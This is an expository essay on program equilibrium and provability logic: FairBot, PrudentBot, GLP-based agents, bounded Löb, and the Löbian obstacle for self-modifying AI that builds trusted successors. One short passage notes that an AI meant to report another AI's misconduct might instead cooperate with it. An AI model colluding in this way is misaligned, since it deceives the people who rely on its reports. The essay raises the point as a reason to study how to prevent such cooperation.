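Gödel's diagonal construction lets FairBot refer to its own code. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

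Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, even though each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the reverse. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. PA also proves that if A ∧ B is provable, then so are A and B separately, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

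The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both extend a common system in which the argument can be carried out.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn FairBot one more point. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They point out that many things in the world are CooperateBots in this sense. One example is a cold virus that does not mutate into something worse, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

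PrudentBot (PB) avoids the fault by also checking how its opponent treats DefectBot (DB), which always defects:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The second condition requires a proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥ that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. To find out what PrudentBot does, we substitute the opponent's choices into the formula:

- DefectBot never cooperates, so the formula becomes □⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊤), which is equivalent to □⊥.
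- CooperateBot always cooperates, so it becomes □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥.
- For PrudentBot itself, let p be PB(PB). We already know that PB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, so the second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which always holds. This leaves p ↔ □p, and Löb's theorem gives p.

| Opponent | PrudentBot cooperates if and only if | Outcome | Weakest system that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
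| DefectBot | □⊥ | defects | PA+1 |
| CooperateBot | □□⊥ | defects | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot | ⊤ | cooperates | PA |

PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot, by a similar argument. The second condition must use the stronger system. If it required a proof in PA, PrudentBot would cooperate with itself only if PA proved ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The condition must also refer to a third agent. Suppose an agent's choice depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's choice against it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA then proves the same thing about FairBot's choice as about CooperateBot's, so the agent cooperates with both.

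### Why GL is enough

PrudentBot uses two proof systems, but a single operator, □, can express provability in both. PA plus an axiom φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ. PA+n is equivalent to PA plus ¬□^n⊥, where □^n stands for n boxes in a row, so "ψ is provable in PA+n" can be written as □(¬□^n⊥ → ψ), a formula of GL.

A modal agent chooses according to a GL formula about its opponent's choices against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. Every such choice appears inside a □. When two modal agents meet, their definitions refer to each other. The fixed-point theorem for GL removes this circularity and leaves a closed formula, which has no variables.

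A closed formula can be evaluated on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., where □φ holds at a world exactly when φ holds at all lower ones. The formula □^n⊥ holds at worlds 0 to n−1 and fails from n onwards. Every closed formula of GL has a constant truth value from some world onwards, and this is its truth value in arithmetic. If the value is constant from world n, then PA+n proves or refutes the formula. Each match between modal agents can therefore be settled by assuming some finite amount of consistency. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a computer program.

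In GLP's notation, the axiom ¬□^n⊥ is ⟨0⟩^n⊤, the worm of n zeros. The tower PA+1, PA+2, PA+3, ... corresponds to the worms 0, 00, 000, ..., and the worm 1 lies above them all. The higher operators do not affect the matches so far. As *On the unification problem for GLP* (2024) notes, GLP is conservative over its fragments, so it proves no new formulas containing only [0].

### An opponent that waits

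A modal agent can use only finitely much of the tower. Barasz and colleagues show this with a family of agents called WaitFairBot_K, abbreviated here to W_K:

W_K(X) ↔ ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → X(W_K)).

The first condition is true, so it never makes W_K defect. But it makes W_K's cooperation hard to prove, because any such proof must also establish ¬□^(K+1)⊥, which PA+K cannot prove. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot reach mutual cooperation with W_K once K is large enough.

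In the chain of worlds, the first condition fails at worlds 0 to K, so W_K defects against everyone there, just like DefectBot. A modal agent's choice at world K depends only on lower worlds, so at K the agent treats W_K as it treats DefectBot. If K is large, the agent therefore defects at K. Since ¬□^K⊥ holds at world K, W_K's second condition then fails at every higher world, and W_K defects there too.

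### FairBot-1

GLP suggests an agent without this limit. Nobody appears to have published it, and the claims about it below are derivations from GLP's axioms, not results from the literature. Let FairBot-1 (FB1) cooperate when its opponent's cooperation is 1-provable, that is, provable from PA plus all true Π_1 sentences:

FB1(X) ↔ [1]X(FB1).

This is an agent in Barasz and colleagues' sense because [1] is an arithmetical formula, but it is not a modal agent because GL has no [1]. It is unexploitable because everything 1-provable is true. Against DefectBot, its formula becomes [1]⊥, which is false, so it defects.

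**FairBot-1 cooperates with FairBot.** Let p be FB1(FB) and q be FB(FB1). Then p ↔ [1]q and q ↔ [0]p. Assume [0](p ∧ q). From [0]p we get q. From [0]q we get [1]q by the axiom [0]q → [1]q, which gives p. PA therefore proves [0](p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), and by Löb's theorem it proves p ∧ q.

**FairBot-1 cooperates with W_K for every K.** Let p be FB1(W_K) and q be W_K(FB1). Then

p ↔ [1]q, q ↔ ⟨0⟩^(K+1)⊤ ∧ [0](⟨0⟩^K⊤ → p).

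Assume [0]p. There are two cases.

- Suppose ⟨0⟩^(K+1)⊤ holds. By the second linking axiom, it is 1-provable. The other half of q follows from [0]p. It begins with [0], so it is also 1-provable, since GLP proves [0]r → [1][0]r. Both halves of q are 1-provable, which gives [1]q.
- Suppose □^(K+1)⊥ holds. GLP proves ⟨1⟩⊤ → ⟨0⟩^(K+1)⊤, so □^(K+1)⊥ implies [1]⊥. Everything is then 1-provable, including q, which again gives [1]q.

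p follows in both cases, so PA proves [0]p → p and hence proves p. FairBot-1 therefore cooperates. W_K cooperates too, because its first condition is true and its second follows from the proof of p.

By comparison, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+n cooperates with W_K only when K is less than n. The bots' behaviour thus reflects the order of the worms. A FairBot whose theory corresponds to a finite string of zeros cooperates with only finitely many of these opponents, while one whose theory corresponds to the worm 1 cooperates with all of them.

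Agents defined with several operators need a fixed-point theorem for GLP so that their matches have definite outcomes. Ignatiev proved one in *On strong provability predicates and the associated modal logics* (online 2014). In *On provability logics with linearly ordered modalities* (2012), Beklemishev, Fernández-Duque and Joosten extended it to any linearly ordered collection of operators and showed that the solutions are unique.

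### What FairBot-1 costs

No computer can run FairBot-1, even with an oracle for the halting problem. Such an oracle can decide whether any Π_1 sentence is true, so a program with one could list all the 1-provable sentences. But if the sentence it was searching for never appeared, the program would run forever and never defect. A program that could decide 1-provability could decide whether any Σ_2 sentence is true, since a Σ_2 sentence is 1-provable exactly when it is true. That requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines that already have a halting oracle, whereas ordinary FairBot needs only an ordinary halting oracle.

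This matters less if the opponent's modal formula is known, because the outcome is then a closed formula of GLP. Such a formula is equivalent to a combination of worms, and all worms are true, so a program could calculate what FairBot-1 would do, although extracting the opponent's formula from arbitrary source code is a separate problem.

FairBot-1 also loses PrudentBot's cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For FairBot-1, that means proving ⟨1⟩⊤, which no PA+n can do because ⟨1⟩⊤ implies the consistency of PA+n. PrudentBot therefore defects, and FairBot-1 defects in return. The two would cooperate if PrudentBot used PA plus ⟨1⟩⊤ instead of PA+1 for the DefectBot check.

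The waiting problem recurs one level up. FairBot-1 fails to cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only if ⟨1⟩⊤ holds and FairBot-1's cooperation is 1-provable, because [1]⟨1⟩⊤ is false. Handling this opponent would require a FairBot-2, which would face the same problem at the next level.

### Is there a best agent?

It is hard to define the best agent. No agent can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the agent's code. The problem remains even if only modal agents are considered. Barasz and colleagues show that whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They reply that PrudentBot may be good enough for the opponents one should expect to meet,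 and that TrollBots are unlikely to arise naturally. This judgement seems reasonable, but they have no theorem to support it.

A modal version of updateless decision theory (UDT) gives a more precise answer and also covers problems other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Modal UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for an action such that "I take this action" provably implies "I get this outcome", and it takes the first such action it finds.

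A problem is fair if GL proves that the outcome depends only on the action taken. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on any fair problem, provided that modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then simplified this condition. Adding enough consistency assumptions to PA settles any given closed formula, so PA+n suffices for some n.

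The right n depends on the problem. For any modal decision theory, there is a fair problem that gives the best outcome only to agents that act differently from that theory. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of UDT that moves up the tower as it searches, using a stronger system for each successive search. A predictor using a still stronger system cannot always predict what this agent will do, and in environments where it can, an agent that always takes the same action may do better than the UDT agent.

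GLP would remove the dependence on n, though this is again a derivation and not a published result. Suppose modal UDT searches for 1-proofs. For a fair problem stated in GL, the true link between actions and outcomes is a closed formula that follows from some ⟨0⟩^n⊤. Since ⟨0⟩^n⊤ is a true Π_1 sentence, it is 1-provable, and so is the link. The agent therefore finds a best action, and it is never misled, because everything 1-provable is true. One agent is then optimal on every fair problem stated in GL, and the problem designed to defeat it has to mention [1].

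### Limited proof searches

Ordinary FairBot cannot be run either, because its search for proofs has no limit. Critch replaced it with FairBot_k, which looks only for proofs of at most k characters. The formula □_k φ means that φ has such a proof. The usual proof of Löb's theorem moves from "φ is provable" to "it is provable that φ is provable". This step makes proofs longer, so a bounded version of the theorem must allow for the added length.

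In Critch's version, p(k) is a statement about a number k, and f(k) is a limit on proof length that must grow fast enough with k. For an efficient proof system, it only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. If the system proves □_(f(k)) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then it proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. If p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with itself" and f(k) = k, the condition holds by the definition of FairBot_k, so FairBot_k cooperates with itself once k is large enough. The same method works for two different agents with different limits, if each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

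No one knows how large k must be. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem, along with verifying the growth condition in Critch's theorem for a specific proof system. Until someone finds a threshold, the theorem does not show that such a search is feasible.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limits on proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that its second check often requires a proof that some other search fails. Without limits, PA+1 can supply this proof by assuming that PA is consistent. When proofs are limited to length about k, the system must prove within that limit that it has no contradiction of length up to about k. Whether such short proofs exist is an open question, and the outcomes of several matches depend on the answer.

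A program can also do without proofs by simulating its opponent. With a small probability ε it cooperates, and otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the result, so two such programs eventually stop simulating each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) proves that this program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate. By definition, the simulator cooperates if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if the simulator provably does, so Löb's theorem applies as before. Players therefore don't need to agree in advance on which of the two methods to use.

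### Imperfect access to source code

Barasz and colleagues say the most artificial part of their setup is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A program then cooperates if the possible opponents it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability.

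This weakens the guarantee against exploitation, because the actual opponent may be one of the exceptions. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Experiments with eight programs, including a bounded FairBot, tested levels of access between these extremes. More information generally led to more cooperation, both in the best equilibrium and in simulated populations where successful programs spread, apart from narrow ranges at low levels of information. Programs can therefore cooperate without perfect access, but only if each can detect some sign of the other's defection.

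They are partly interested in preventing cooperation. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperation between the two may mean collusion against the people who rely on them.

### Current work

Research on these agents continues. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's equilibrium from Löb's theorem in an appendix, and Levine's survey introduces mathematicians to the field and its open problems. Levine also describes logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, as a way for an agent to judge what an opponent is likely to do before finding a proof.

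Duclaux and colleagues verified their results about bounded agents in Lean, with AI agents writing most of the 159,000 lines. They also settled an open question about how the bounded FairBot plays against its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. The bounded FairBot is unexploitable, so it is the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues also cite Berns's separate Lean version of the original modal agents, which has no limit on proof length. All this work uses a single provability operator or a bounded version of it.

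## Chains of successors that trust one another

FairBot needs to know only how its opponent will play one game. But an AI system that builds a successor or rewrites its own code hands over all its later decisions, so it needs some assurance that those decisions will serve its goal. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for agents that act only on proofs. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

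### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T and has a goal G. It takes an action b only if T proves b → G, i.e. that if the agent takes b, G comes about. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′ in place of T.

The agent cannot simply check the successor's future decisions one by one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe this as the Vingean principle: an account of trust must allow for successors whose choices their builder cannot predict. The agent therefore needs a general statement:

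for every action b, if T′ proves b → G, then b → G.

If T′ is T itself, Löb's theorem implies that, for each action b, T proves "if T proves b → G, then b → G" only when it already proves b → G. The agent could therefore approve an equal successor only if it could prove that every possible action achieves the goal, including the disastrous ones, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still approve a successor with a weaker theory, but that successor must choose a still weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation loses some mathematical strength.

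The obstacle also limits an agent's trust in its own future proofs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that reasons in a theory S and has proved that, for every n, it can prove A(n). If S is consistent, contains PA and has mechanically listable axioms, the machine cannot always conclude that A(n) holds for every n. For example, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in S". S proves that every A(n) is provable, because if n codes no such proof, a finite check shows this, and if n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything. Concluding that every A(n) holds would therefore give S a proof of its own consistency.

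Stronger provability operators do not remove the obstacle. GLP proves [n+1]([n]p → p) for every p:

- If [n]p holds, then p is (n+1)-provable by the first linking axiom, and so is [n]p → p.
- If [n]p fails, then ¬[n]p is (n+1)-provable by the second linking axiom, and again so is [n]p → p.

An agent that acts on (n+1)-proofs can therefore trust a successor that acts on n-proofs, at least if the successor has finitely many possible actions. But Löb's axiom, [n]([n]p → p) → [n]p, prevents an agent that acts on n-proofs from trusting a successor that also acts on n-proofs. An agent that acts on 5-proofs can have five generations of successors, the last of which acts on ordinary proofs.

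### Can trust descend for ever?

In an endless chain, each theory would have to prove at least that the next one is consistent. If every theory is PA plus a worm, the chain must end, because each step lowers the worm's ordinal. The founder can still leave the chain's length open. PA plus the worm 1 proves the consistency of PA plus any finite string of zeros, so the founder can choose the string's length when it builds its successor.

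A circle of theories fails too. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that the first theory could combine all the consistency proofs around the circle into a proof of its own consistency.

The obvious infinite sequence takes T_n to be PA plus, for each formula φ, the axiom that if T_(n+1) proves φ, then φ. Each theory is defined in terms of the next, without end, but *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that these definitions have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. If T_(n+1) is inconsistent, these axioms make T_n inconsistent too, so the definitions hold when every T_n is inconsistent. Since this is the only solution, the sequence is useless.

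### Fallenstein's sequence

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sequence that works at a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines

T_n = PA + (ψ(n) → "T_(n+1) is consistent").

Here ψ(n) means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove any single case by checking n. So T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. The sequence avoids inconsistency because PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that would prove ZFC consistent.

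To show that the theories are consistent, we reason in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of T_n adds nothing and T_n is PA. It follows that T_(n−1) is PA+1, T_(n−2) is PA+2, and so on down to T_0, which is PA+n. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.

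Suppose that T_0 is inconsistent. ZFC would prove this, because the inconsistency of T_0 would be a true Σ_1 sentence. ZFC would then prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T_0 is too. Every later theory in the chain is then also consistent, because if T_(n+1) were inconsistent, T_n would prove both that T_(n+1) is consistent and that it is not.

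The theories are also sound, meaning that all their theorems are true. The only axiom of T_n outside PA states that if ψ(n) holds, then T_(n+1) is consistent. This axiom is true because T_(n+1) is consistent. Fallenstein adds that ψ(n) could refer to proofs in T_0 instead of ZFC. The argument then assumes only that every PA+n is consistent.

Consistency is enough for a goal G such as "the world is never destroyed". If a finite computation can determine whether the world has been destroyed by a given time, G is Π_1. If a finite computation can also determine whether the agent takes action b, then b → G is Π_1 too. A consistent theory containing PA proves no false Π_1 sentence, so T_n proves that every such sentence b → G provable in T_(n+1) is true. An agent using T_0 can therefore build one using T_1, which can build one using T_2, and so on forever.

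Each theory still proves slightly less than the one before. T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) does, so proof-theoretic ordinals never rise along the sequence. They also cannot fall forever, so they eventually stay the same. This holds even for the fine measure that gives PA and PA+1 different ordinals.

### The sequence that proves too much

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found consistent theories T_n that each prove the full soundness of the next, formula by formula. These theories would support goals of any complexity, but they are unsound. Albert Visser had constructed such a sequence in 1988. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, T_n contains full reflection for T_(n+1) if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), and is a weak base theory otherwise.

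To see what goes wrong, let D be the sentence "ZF is consistent and some T_n is 1-consistent". We assume D and reason in the base theory.

- Since ZF is consistent, T_n contains reflection for T_(n+1), so it proves that T_(n+1) is 1-consistent.
- "ZF is consistent" is a true Π_1 sentence, and a 1-consistent theory is consistent with every such sentence.
- So T_n plus "ZF is consistent" is a consistent theory, and it proves D.

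The base theory plus D therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Hence the base theory refutes D. But T_0 proves that T_1 is 1-consistent, so T_0 must prove that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent that relied on T_0 could fail badly. Suppose its goal is to switch off a pump eventually, and it considers a plan to search for a contradiction in ZF and switch off the pump as soon as it finds one. T_0 proves that the plan will work, but the pump would run for ever.

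Fallenstein's sequence avoids this because each of its theories proves only that the next one is consistent. A consistent theory can still be incompatible with the true sentence "ZFC is consistent", so the second step of the argument fails.

### How much trust can pass down the chain

Haim Gaifman had asked long before whether a program could list an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that it could, and that the theories can even be sound. They also showed that PA cannot prove, as one general statement, that every theory in such a sequence proves the next consistent. An agent can thus verify any particular link in Fallenstein's chain, even though PA cannot prove that all the links hold.

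Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved that no such sequence exists for 2-consistency. Let E be the sentence "some program lists a sequence of theories, the first is 2-consistent, and each proves that the next is 2-consistent". If E is true, then the first theory, T_0, can be removed from such a sequence. The claim that each remaining theory proves the next 2-consistent is Π_2, since it says that for every n there is a proof. This claim is true and T_0 is 2-consistent, so adding the claim to T_0 gives a consistent theory. That theory proves E, because T_0 proves that T_1 is 2-consistent. So EA plus E proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem E is false.

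The proof does not carry over to 1-consistency, because a 1-consistent theory need not be consistent with every true Π_2 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh in fact constructed a sequence for 1-consistency. Its nth theory is EA plus a sentence with two parts:

- some number p codes a proof in IΣ_2 of a false Σ_1 sentence;
- a theory built by iterating Π_2 reflection over EA p − n times proves only true Π_2 sentences.

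The first part is false, but each theory proves only true Π_2 sentences. The construction doesn't work over PA, because PA proves that the Σ_1 theorems of IΣ_2 are true and so refutes the added sentences.

Łełyk and Walsh's more general construction works over PA, where all the theories are sound. T_n asserts that T_(n+1) is 1-consistent, provided that a certain strong theory has no proof, with code at most n, of a false Σ_1 sentence. The strong theory contains every finite iteration of 1-consistency over PA. The condition holds for every n, but the statement that it does is Π_2, so the argument showing that Visser's theories are unsound does not apply.

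Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether 2-consistency sequences exist if the listing program may use an oracle for the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula encodes the sequence:

| What the formula defines | 2-consistency sequence exists for | No sequence exists for |
|---|---|---|
| the axioms of each theory | some Π_1 formula | any Σ_1 formula |
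| a program that lists each theory's axioms | some Π_2 formula | any Σ_2 formula |

The answer is yes when the formula defines the axioms, because a halting oracle can decide Π_1 formulas. It is no when the formula defines programs, because Σ_2 formulas can define everything that a halting oracle can decide. In the second row, each theory must prove that any program fitting the definition of the next theory lists a 2-consistent one. With Σ_2 formulas, it does not help to let each theory prove this about the actual program instead, as long as the theory also proves that some program fits the definition.

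These more complex sequences probably matter little for AI. If each program writes the next one without outside input, the chain is computable, and Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem applies to it.

For stronger kinds of soundness, even complex sequences are impossible. Pakhomov and Walsh studied extensions of ACA_0, which adds sets of numbers to PA without adding any theorems about numbers alone. They showed that there is no infinite descent in which every theory's theorems of the form "for every set X, ..." are true and each theory proves this about the next. They used this to give a new proof that the worms are well-ordered. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) applies such results to the puzzle of why natural theories seem to be well-ordered. The results imply that an infinite descent must be complicated to define or include unsound theories.

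### Which goals survive

Since n-consistency is the same as soundness for Σ_n and Π_(n+1) sentences, these results show which kinds of goal an endless chain can preserve. The table assumes that a finite computation can determine what has happened by any given time.

| Goal | Form | General guarantee needed | Endless computable chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is never destroyed | Π_1 | consistency | yes |
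| Someone diverts the asteroid at some point | Σ_1 | 1-consistency | yes |
| Someone eventually repairs every fault | Π_2 | 1-consistency | yes |
| From some day on, no reactor ever leaks | Σ_2 | 2-consistency | no |

Fallenstein makes the argument only for Π_1 goals. Extending it to the other rows is an inference from the theorems about sequences, and nobody appears to have published it. The inference is short, because if T_n proves that T_(n+1) is 1-consistent, then T_n also proves that all of T_(n+1)'s Π_2 theorems are true, including those of the form b → G for a Π_2 goal G.

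The negative answer for Σ_2 goals applies only to a guarantee that covers every Σ_2 sentence. An agent with one particular Σ_2 goal G needs only the sentences b → G, and the theorem does not rule this out. The founder may also be able to replace the goal with a simpler one. For example, "From 2040 on, no reactor ever leaks" is Π_1, so Fallenstein's sequence is enough if the founder can commit to a date.

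### Trust without a proof of soundness

Some people deny that the Löbian obstacle is a real problem. They argue that an agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on its theory being sound, although it cannot prove this, and that it could rely equally on another agent's proofs in the same theory. On this view, trust is a belief about how the theory relates to the world and does not need to be a theorem. I find this persuasive as an account of why we trust PA, but the belief makes no difference unless the agent's rule for acting changes, and the new rule has to be stated. Adding "T is sound" to T as an axiom only gives a stronger theory that still cannot prove its own soundness.

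Weaver considers one such rule, which lets the machine act on a proof that A is provable whenever it could act on a proof of A. The machine can then use a theorem that its assistant has proved, without checking the proof line by line. But the rule does not cover a proof of "A is true or A is provable", which also seems a good enough reason to act. It also does not cover the earlier case where the machine proves that every A(n) is provable.

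Weaver solves this by adding a predicate for "assertible", which applies to sentences that have a perfect justification. The theory contains the principle that if A, then A is assertible, but not the converse, and it does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. It proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, so a machine can safely act on assertible sentences. The designer still has to trust that the arithmetic is sound.

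In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) instead drops the assumption, used in Löb's theorem, that an agent which believes something also believes that it believes it. This corresponds to Löb's third condition, that provable sentences are provably provable. Without this assumption, an agent can believe that its beliefs are consistent. However, the assumption can't be dropped for an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA, because any proof in PA can be checked within PA.

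The proposed logics also have a more serious problem, which comes from their knowledge operator K. It has the axiom Kp → p and a rule that every theorem is known. Ahrenbach insists that agents must be able to reason about self-referential sentences, so there is a sentence L equivalent to ¬KL. If KL holds, then L holds, and therefore ¬KL. This proves ¬KL, and hence L, so the rule gives KL, a contradiction. Richard Montague published this kind of argument in 1963, and it does not use the assumption that Ahrenbach drops. The argument does not apply to the belief operator, because belief does not imply truth.

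Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced Christiano's result that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities in a nearly consistent way. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. For example, the system gives the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%" a probability of 30%. It is certain that this probability is within any chosen margin of 30%, but not certain that it is exactly 30%.

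According to the announcement, this does not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, and nobody had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use them. In the discussion, a reader described a choice between a safe 5 points and an option that would in fact yield 10. An agent could satisfy all of Christiano's conditions and still take the 5. The agent is almost certain that it won't choose the other option, so the conditions barely constrain what it expects to happen if it does.

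Demski and colleagues study agents that maximize expected utility rather than acting only on proofs. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it fixes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

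The other version makes each decision separately, which is closer to the original problem. Its theorem also assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent would also judge each action in that policy to be at least as good. This rules out cases where the agent fails to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent's own decisions are good.
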